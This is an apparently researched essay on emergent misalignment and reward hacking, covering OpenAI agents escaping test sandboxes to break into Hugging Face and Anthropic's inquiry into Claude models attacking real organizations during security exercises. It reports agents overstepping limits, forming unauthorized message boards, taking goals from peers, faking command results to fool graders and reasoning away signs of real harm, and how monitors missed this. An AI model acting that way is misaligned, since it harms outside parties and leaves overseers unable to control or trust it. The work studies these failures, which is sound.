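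Repair may also be harder than OpenAI's result suggests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and even protect it from a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and risky advice could corrupt the repaired model again. They didn't test GPT-4o or insecure code, so their result doesn't overturn OpenAI's, but it is a reason to check whether other quick repairs depend on superficial features such as length.

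Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenged the persona explanation most directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that bad behavior spreads to questions that resemble the training data and fades as the resemblance weakens. They measured each question's distance from the training data by running it through the original model and comparing the model's internal activity with the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning the model, they scored how malicious its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance grew and 0 would mean no relation. They used the layer of each network where the relation was strongest, which makes the correlation look stronger, but they found the relation in many other layers too.

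They also rewrote the training examples in a different format while keeping the content. For instance, they presented bad medical advice as the output of a small program, and insecure code as a reply to someone asking for tips. The rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. If the model had simply taken on an evil character, the format should matter less. But the rate fell whichever way they converted the examples, so the rewriting itself may have caused some of the drop.

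As a further test, Li and colleagues told ordinary models to act evil and found that, on average, the models' malice had almost no correlation with distance. They took this as evidence that emergent misalignment isn't a change of persona. But individual models often showed a strong correlation, in different directions. It was −0.66 in one of the four models and +0.69 in another.

The two explanations are compatible. Training could make a model adopt a malicious character more readily, as a mild version of the persona account holds, but mostly in situations that resemble the training. The work on distance rules out the idea that a model trained on one bad habit behaves equally badly in every situation. For the claim that small and large accidents share causes, this means a model that cheats on programming tests is most likely to do serious harm in work that resembles programming.

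### When models discover the cheating themselves

In most of these experiments, the model imitated finished examples of misconduct, such as insecure code or bad car advice. This differs from reward hacking, in which a model finds a trick and is rewarded for it. Imitation may exaggerate the spread to serious misconduct, because 6,000 complete answers contain far more information about the character of whoever wrote them than a series of scores does.

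The OpenAI team tested part of this objection by training o3-mini through reinforcement learning with a grader that preferred wrong answers. The model received only scores, and it still became broadly misaligned. However, this grader rewarded harm directly rather than failing to detect a shortcut. The team got a different result when they looked at real reward hacking.

| What the model learned | How it learned | Result on the main test of misconduct |
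|---|---|---|
| Insecure code or bad advice | Imitating examples | Broad misconduct |
| Insecure code or bad advice | Scores from a grader that preferred it | Broad misconduct |
| Cheating on programming tests | Imitating examples | 0% |
| Cheating on programming tests | Scores from a grader that missed it | 0% |

The main test had 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The last row covers a version of o3-mini that had come to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks but still gave no malicious answers. A copy trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader hardly ever cheated and also gave no malicious answers.

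On other tests, the copy that cheated was more likely than the other copy to answer confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of its goal. The GPT-4o model trained on examples of cheating got worse in the same ways, and also invented more facts about events it couldn't know about. Its toxic persona feature was more active than in an honest copy, but less active than in the models trained on bad advice. The cheating had spread to dishonesty and carelessness at work, but not to open malice.

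Results from other laboratories vary. Carson Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that a version of Anthropic's Claude 2 that had learned milder cheating tampered with its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, compared with none in 100,000 for the original. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its own programming exercises became misaligned on a wide range of unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute corrected judges that had counted gibberish and academic discussion as misconduct. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reported that open models consistently learned to cheat but became misaligned inconsistently and mostly at low rates. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found an average increase in misalignment across several training runs. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment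 in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, found that two open models that discovered cheating for themselves cheated more on new tasks but showed essentially no broader misconduct. The same models did become misaligned by imitating bad examples.

The evidence that one kind of cheating spreads to other kinds is much stronger than the evidence that cheating spreads to malice. Cheating spread to other kinds of cheating in both older and newer models, and both when models learned by imitation and when they learned from reward. This fits the finding by Højmark and colleagues that a model trained to cheat became more responsive to whatever it believed its grader wanted. Whether cheating spreads to broad misconduct seems to depend on the model, the tasks and how the model learned, and nobody has yet shown which matters most.

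OpenAI's o3-mini passed every question about ruling the world, even though it had become more likely to disable a safety check. Acceptable answers in conversation are therefore poor evidence that a model's cheating is harmless. A better test would give the model tasks similar to those on which it learned to cheat, but with higher stakes and no mention of a reward.

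## July 2026: OpenAI models break into Hugging Face to cheat on a test

In July 2026 OpenAI nearly ran a test of this kind by accident. It was measuring how well several models could hack, and ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions away from real systems. Hundreds of copies of the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, released a separate analysis.

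### From a note in May to the break-in

The incident began during training on May 8, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files, but it had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent kept trying for a long time. It tried to reach the internet through an internal store of software packages, one of the few things it could use. The attempt failed but left a file in the store.

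Four days later an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board, which OpenAI had never intended. By May 26 agents had reached the internet, partly by using tips from the board. Around that time a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some forbidden internet access.

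On June 26, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and to the message board, but the people on call said there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI revoked their access, blocked the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the store, which also erased the messages. It resumed testing on July 7.

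The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those that later joined the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

On July 8 the agents found another way to leave messages and got back onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw. Two days later one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and posted them for the others. Between July 11 and 13, agents used stolen access and more previously unknown flaws to run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data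 into a public dataset. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in its analysis, according to The Decoder.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained administrator control of a cluster of computers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents, and it admitted its part on July 21.

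### Rewards for getting around obstacles

OpenAI went back through millions of records of its models' work and found that cheating on tasks and probing the computers around them had become more common during training that contributed to the research model.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time, and training rewarded that too. This agent had arguably done what it was told. OpenAI points out that people often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide which ones to reward.

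No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck had a reason to look around, and more time to do it than agents that could finish an easier task and stop.

OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products do, and those agents were more likely to join the board. Part of the reason could be that they had more time to do it. If an agent has a 1% chance each hour of trying something out of bounds, the chance that it has done so at least once is about 3% after three hours and 38% after two days, even if it never becomes more inclined to. But OpenAI also found that agents often turned to riskier methods as they kept failing.

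All this effort did not improve their scores. Within hours of setting up the new board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had been told they would fail if they used anything but the specified weakness, and the published description of ExploitGym led them to expect the grader to check this. OpenAI's own version of the test did not. The agents spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist, which OpenAI called "a failed metagame".

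The warning against cheating may therefore have made things worse. Without it, many agents would probably have submitted a flag they hadn't earned, which would have spoiled a test result but caused little other harm.

OpenAI named four patterns of misaligned behavior that contributed to the break-in:

- reward hacking, which it illustrated with its own boat-racing agent from 2016;
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible;
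- unauthorized communication;
- agents adopting goals from one another.

The habit of leaving messages probably came from legitimate training. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official channel, and it thinks some learned to collaborate when none was available. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

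The last pattern shows how an agent could drop an objection. One agent held off running code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorized it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission. A few agents did refuse to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

### What the outside investigators found

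For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers, one of them from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

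Nobody could read that much in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. They noticed no lies but couldn't rule them out. OpenAI also chose the dates they examined and could remove confidential details, though the investigators said nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

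Their account differs from OpenAI's mainly on what the agents wanted and how far they got in falsifying records.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | A primary driver was the search for solutions, though many already had the flag and were worried about the grader | Mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it |
| Tampering with records | No attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see | About 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results, all in small tests |
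| Causes in training | Rewards for cheating, probing and improvised communication | Outside the investigation |

The two accounts of the agents' motive overlap. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most wanted both. The main motive was learning about the grader for around 60% and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. *Deviant Machines* (2026) calls the motive contested and reports that Hugging Face's forensic work pointed to a search for solutions.

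Still, an agent that studies its grader to fake an honest performance could use what it learns on every task that grader scores, while stealing an answer only helps it cheat on one task. In the chain of steps that Ngo and colleagues described, going from stealing answers to studying the grader is the move from ordinary reward hacking to cheating where supervisors won't notice.

The statements about tampering are harder to reconcile. METR and Redwood found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. But an agent had to take visible steps before it could fake anything, and those steps stayed in the record, so a careful reader could have discovered the faked results. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader and hardly ever reasoned about hiding from people at OpenAI. Some were less open with Hugging Face, including one that submitted a malicious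 change to the company's code and labeled it as temporary diagnostics.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The investigators found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

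They also described behavior that reward hacking doesn't easily explain. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the other agents. Many believed they had already failed because they had seen the flag too early, so they thought they had little to lose. But an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help the others. OpenAI's explanation, that training had made agents too ready to collaborate, fits this behavior better.

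### Cheating, containment and missed warnings

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on bridging near-term and long-term concerns, interpreted the incident as reward hacking, an old problem that became dangerous because the models had become so good at hacking. He told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that the models had followed the goal they were given "in the cleverest way" they could think of. He saw no sign of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue its assigned goal while pursuing another.

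ÓhÉigeartaigh spoke on July 22, five weeks before METR and Redwood reported the faked records. The agents planned to deceive their grader, so the incident involved more deception than people knew at the time. But they mostly did so to pass the test they had been set, rather than to hide a separate goal. The agents that drifted away from the test altogether are harder to square with his reading. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, meaning work for the group.

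The incident can also be read as mainly a problem of containment. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its customers' versions have, in order to measure the models' full ability. It later tested how often a model attacks the systems around an ExploitGym task, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of OpenAI's products.

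That is a large effect, especially since telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one task in METR's 2025 tests. But OpenAI's technical report describes the experiments as preliminary, and a 100-fold reduction leaves some risk when a company runs so many agents. If 1,200 agents out of 30,000 would otherwise join a message board, 12 still would. Those 12 might never find one another, but one of them might find leaked credentials.

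Attempts to repeat the incident suggest that it didn't depend on one company's training. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), researchers gave the Chinese model GLM 5.2 an impossible task in an environment where a message board already offered ways out. The model hacked beyond the limits of its task at very high rates and rarely expressed ethical reservations, though it admitted afterward that it had cheated and that this was wrong. Because the board supplied the ways out, the experiment showed more about whether a model would use them than whether it could find them itself. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that agents began to coordinate once a single line in their configuration listed a shared message board. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no agent passed a key to another.

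Stronger containment would have prevented the harm, but weak containment doesn't explain why the agents tried to break out. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) separates these questions by dividing the incident into five stages. An agent takes a shortcut, escapes, obtains usable access, continues long enough to act, and avoids detection until it has affected something outside. Only the shortcut is reward hacking. METR had seen o3 take shortcuts the year before, but o3 had tampered only with the test it was taking.

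The remaining explanation is that people at OpenAI knew enough to stop the agents but didn't pass on what they knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed this part of the company's report. One team had seen the message board in May, and the responders in June had connected it to the hacking test. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand how much the agents had been communicating. They treated the outage as a security flaw, fixed the flaw, and allowed the same kind of test to start again.

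OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after learning exactly what to look for. The failure resembles Uber's before the Tempe crash, when the company filmed its operators but rarely watched the recordings.

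Critics thought OpenAI had been slow to accept this. Its first announcement was titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* that it was "very obviously a PR announcement first". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's duties as a nonprofit, argued that employees had made safety decisions at every step, including how quickly to restart the tests. By August, OpenAI had conceded that it should have responded faster to early signals. It now expects staff to pause a run after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

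As in Tempe, these explanations are compatible, and any of several changes might have prevented the harm. The organizational explanation has the strongest evidence because it rests on dated alerts and decisions. The account of how training affected the models relies more on inference.

### How far the case supports a shared cause

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. A warning shot is useful only if a larger accident would start in a similar way, so calling the break-in one implies some version of the claim that small and large accidents share causes.

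The idea that small and large accidents share causes is easiest to defend if it means only that the boat and the agents both pursued a score in a way their designers hadn't intended. Even then the match is loose, because the boat's trick raised its score and the agents got nothing from theirs.

There is also fair evidence that one feature of training can cause both small and large failures. Training rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, that behavior became more common, and the same model later got around obstacles on real companies' systems. OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed". It couldn't measure their effect because it had no copy of the model trained the same way but without rewards for cheating. Rewards for teamwork seem to have contributed too, and those weren't faulty in the way a reward for a stolen answer is.

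The case bears most directly on whether learning a small failure makes a large one more likely in the same system. The research model had trained while the first message board was open, and its copies built a second one during the test. This is the closest thing so far to an example outside the laboratory. But the agents mostly repeated their training behavior at a larger scale, on closely similar work, and didn't turn to some unrelated kind of malice. That agrees with the experiments on o3-mini, in which cheating spread to other careless and dishonest work but not to open malice. It also agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that misconduct fades as tasks become less like the training.

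Hägele and colleagues expected models' failures to become more erratic on long tasks, except where developers had rewarded the wrong thing. The July incident fits that exception. The agents were often disorganized and got in one another's way, but hundreds of them pursued the same wrong aim for days.

No one has yet tested whether one remedy would work for both small and large failures. OpenAI has started to reward models for recognizing a broken task and stopping, which might reduce both fake benchmark results and break-ins. The 100-fold reduction came from changing the conditions in which a model ran, and that work did not test whether preventing minor cheating would also prevent attacks.

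A single break-in can't show how often such break-ins happen. Companies run enormous numbers of tests that include impossible tasks, and nobody has counted how many ended with an agent giving up. METR and Redwood didn't examine whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The damage was also modest compared with the catastrophes that worried Bostrom, so reasoning from this accident to one of those is still extrapolation.

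The Decoder reports that METR would like companies to look for the causes of such behavior by removing parts of a model's training data and checking whether the behavior changes. Investigations of other incidents, such as Anthropic's inquiry into four break-ins by its Claude models, can also help.

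## 2026: Anthropic's inquiry into four break-ins by Claude models

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests for anything similar. On July 30 it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had made contact with two of them by then, and neither had noticed the break-in. In early September Anthropic published a longer inquiry, in which it added a fourth incident and withdrew its first explanation. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other incidents as serious.

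### Four tests with an open internet connection

All four incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In each exercise, the model had to break into a target machine in an invented scenario and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions also didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do. In each run, a single copy of a model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

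| Model | Why it looked beyond the exercise | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through software that an invented employee would install | Published malicious software in a public registry, then used credentials leaked from one outside system to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing more |
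| An internal research model | The test had automatically shut down its target | Broke into an unrelated company's systems and downloaded files | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It couldn't find the text, and a real company had almost the same name as the invented one | Copied the company's user data and, in one run, deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
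| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its own target unreachable | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its computing allowance |

The damage could have been greater. Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's software, but Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely install new software to check it. The registry removed the software in less than an hour.

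Three of the four models went looking elsewhere because they were stuck, as many of OpenAI's agents had been. The version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up by using a command that should have ended the task, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and in their written reasoning the models mostly described the systems they found as part of it. The company concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they mistakenly, but arguably reasonably, believed the targets were simulated.

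By August 31, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it was also blaming two faults in the models. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their own statements. It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had not yet run the experiments that could test those statements.

The new explanation also changed which model looked worst. In July it was Opus 4.7, which had written that its target was real and carried on. The research model looked best because it had stopped, and Anthropic cited this as part of the reason for its "cautious optimism". But when researchers reran that model from the point where it recognized the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. By September, Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, which had nearly always written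 down a reason to think nobody real would be hurt.

The researchers read the models' reasoning, examined their internal activity, and paused old transcripts to ask the model what it thought it was doing. They also edited the evidence in a transcript and let the model continue from there, while another Claude model simulated the responses of the outside systems. The results pointed to two faults, which Anthropic called biased reasoning and recklessness.

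### Biased reasoning about what was real

Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. To look for it, the researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from the systems around it to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly judged about 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and, for the rest, ignored the question of whether the system was real.

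This comparison overstates the bias somewhat. Mythos 5 had been told it was in a simulation, so it had good reason to doubt any single sign of reality. But it should have weighed the signs together. Suppose a model starts 99% sure that everything is simulated, then sees independent signs that are each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one sign, it should still be about 97% sure that everything is simulated. After five, it should be only about 29% sure, and after ten it should be almost certain that the internet is real.

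Mythos 5, by contrast, acknowledged possible effects on the real world less often as the run went on. When researchers paused the transcript soon after the model had committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged them in about 88% of its answers. Less than a tenth of the run later, the figure was about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the software. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of cases when the researchers described its answer as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, and in 13% otherwise.

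The edited transcripts are stronger evidence because they show whether the model's beliefs affected what it did. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the researchers added signs that the registry was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of reruns.

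The research model had a milder form of the same problem. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided it was in a complete replica. It judged that 31% of its evidence pointed to the real internet, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece judged that 66% did. When questioned afterward, the research model always admitted at least some bias.

Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being dishonest. It used a tool that turns a network's internal activity into a written description. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions showed signs of "this is real". These descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. The evidence therefore fits someone making excuses at least as well as it fits the robot imagined by Hubinger and colleagues, which understands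 its situation and deliberately waits to misbehave.

### Recklessness

The Opus 4.7 case shows that a model can do harm even when it recognizes that its target is real. When researchers asked the model about its target, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real. It also answered 75% of the time that it had permission to attack, usually on the grounds that it could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched. When they asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

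More evidence that the company was real did not change Opus 4.7's behavior, but evidence about permission did. In reruns of the original transcript, the model kept interacting with the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23%, mostly harmless browsing, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. The model could respect a stated limit, but it almost never asked whether there was one.

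Such reminders wore off quickly. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to leave alone any system its task didn't name, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns. When three more turns passed between the reminder and the next harmful step, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. But a rerun starts partway through a long attack, so the model may instead be continuing the pattern it sees in the transcript.

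When the researchers gave the research model a command to end a broken task without penalty, it used the command in every rerun, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This suggests that it had attacked other systems largely because it had no acceptable way to fail.

A separate incident makes it harder to blame the break-ins on the faulty connection alone. In July, AISI ran its own security tests on Mythos 5 and deliberately gave it internet access. The model took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

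Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, studied that run for AISI and also concluded that the model had engaged in motivated reasoning. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test. When they asked the model directly, it usually agreed that an attack would hurt a real person, but when they let it continue with all 16 edits in place, it attacked every time. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

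### How often newer models do the same

Anthropic built simulated versions of the four incidents because the incidents alone can't show how common such behavior is. In one simulation, a model gets a security exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%.

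That is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 was an outlier. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did something severely harmful in 21% and 22% of runs, less often than either newer model. These figures don't estimate how often models cause such harm in ordinary use, because the AI that ran the simulation was trying to provoke it.

In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. The results are hard to interpret because the model was in fact in a simulation, and a model that attacks only what it correctly recognizes as fake might be safe. Developers can't assume that a model will tell the difference, however, because Mythos 5 had also called the real internet fake.

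Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that the test was about their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of samples. The improvement could come from better character, better detection of tests, or both. The problem wasn't confined to one company, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver the code in 32% of samples, although it usually said that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

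Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, though its own tests give some reason to doubt this. In simulated software and data engineering jobs that a model could finish only by crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### Known faults without a known cause

Anthropic concluded that the incidents were known kinds of failure with worse consequences, rather than a new kind of misalignment. The models kept to their assigned tasks, didn't work with other agents and didn't hide what they had done. Testing before the incidents had found milder cases. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical and then talked itself into doing it, and an earlier Mythos model had searched for users' credentials. During training, Mythos 5 sometimes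 decided that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests wouldn't check for it.

Someone who believes that small and large accidents share causes would expect this. They would also expect training to have encouraged the small excuses, but Anthropic found little sign of that. For Mythos 5, the share of training episodes with mild biased reasoning fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training. In other models it fell or stayed about level. The mild cases also didn't predict the severe ones.

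| Model | Late training episodes with mild biased reasoning | Average biased reasoning in simulated tests, from 1 (best) to 10 | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | Above 4.5 | 21% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.0% | About 4 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | About 1.7 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | About 1.6 | 33% |

Mythos 5 made the fewest small excuses late in training and did by far the most harm. Opus 4.6 reasoned at least as badly in the simulated tests but acted much less harmfully. The models trained on different mixtures of tasks, and other AI models did the scoring, so the comparison is rough. Still, a developer who had watched only the rate of small excuses would have expected a different model to do the most harm.

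Distributional shift, the difference between the conditions of training and those of use, may explain part of this. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place on imitation websites and computers, where a model that judged a payment page to be fake was correct. In the incidents, drawing the same conclusion from similar evidence was a mistake. More practice on imitation websites would only strengthen the wrong habit. Anthropic offers this as a possible cause but has not shown that it led to the incidents.

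Amodei and colleagues hoped that a system in unfamiliar conditions would notice this and then act cautiously or ask for help. Mythos 5 often noticed when the researchers made the evidence plainer, but went ahead anyway. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real. Distributional shift can explain a wrong belief about the surroundings, but these models also needed a reason to stop when they had doubts.

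Anthropic never found a single root cause, but two of its experiments connect training with serious misconduct. In the first, researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models they tested ever did. This is good evidence that learning to cheat can make a much worse act more likely, although the researchers made the attack easy on purpose and the training encouraged far more cheating than a company would normally want.

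The second experiment tested a remedy. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are impossible to complete honestly, and a model earns reward on them only by accepting failure. Researchers took the same partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued training it with a wider set of these tasks. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version of Mythos 5. Training the model to accept failure on harmless tasks therefore reduced biased reasoning in simulations of much more serious ones.

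Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. How the company weighed safety against the appeal of its product partly explains the model's behavior, as Raji and Dobbe would have predicted.

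### What the tests and monitors missed

Anthropic's tests before release didn't show that the problem could be this severe. Nobody had thought to test the combination of conditions that caused it, which was a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its tests, along with other simulated versions of the incidents. These should catch a repeat, but they might miss a failure caused by a different combination of conditions.

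One of the company's monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts afterward, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though, since the monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Other safeguards would have done better, including the filters on Anthropic's public models and new monitors that can block an action before it happens.

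Most of this evidence comes from a company studying its own products, often with its own models as graders. Anthropic therefore signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of a different document and relies solely on that document.
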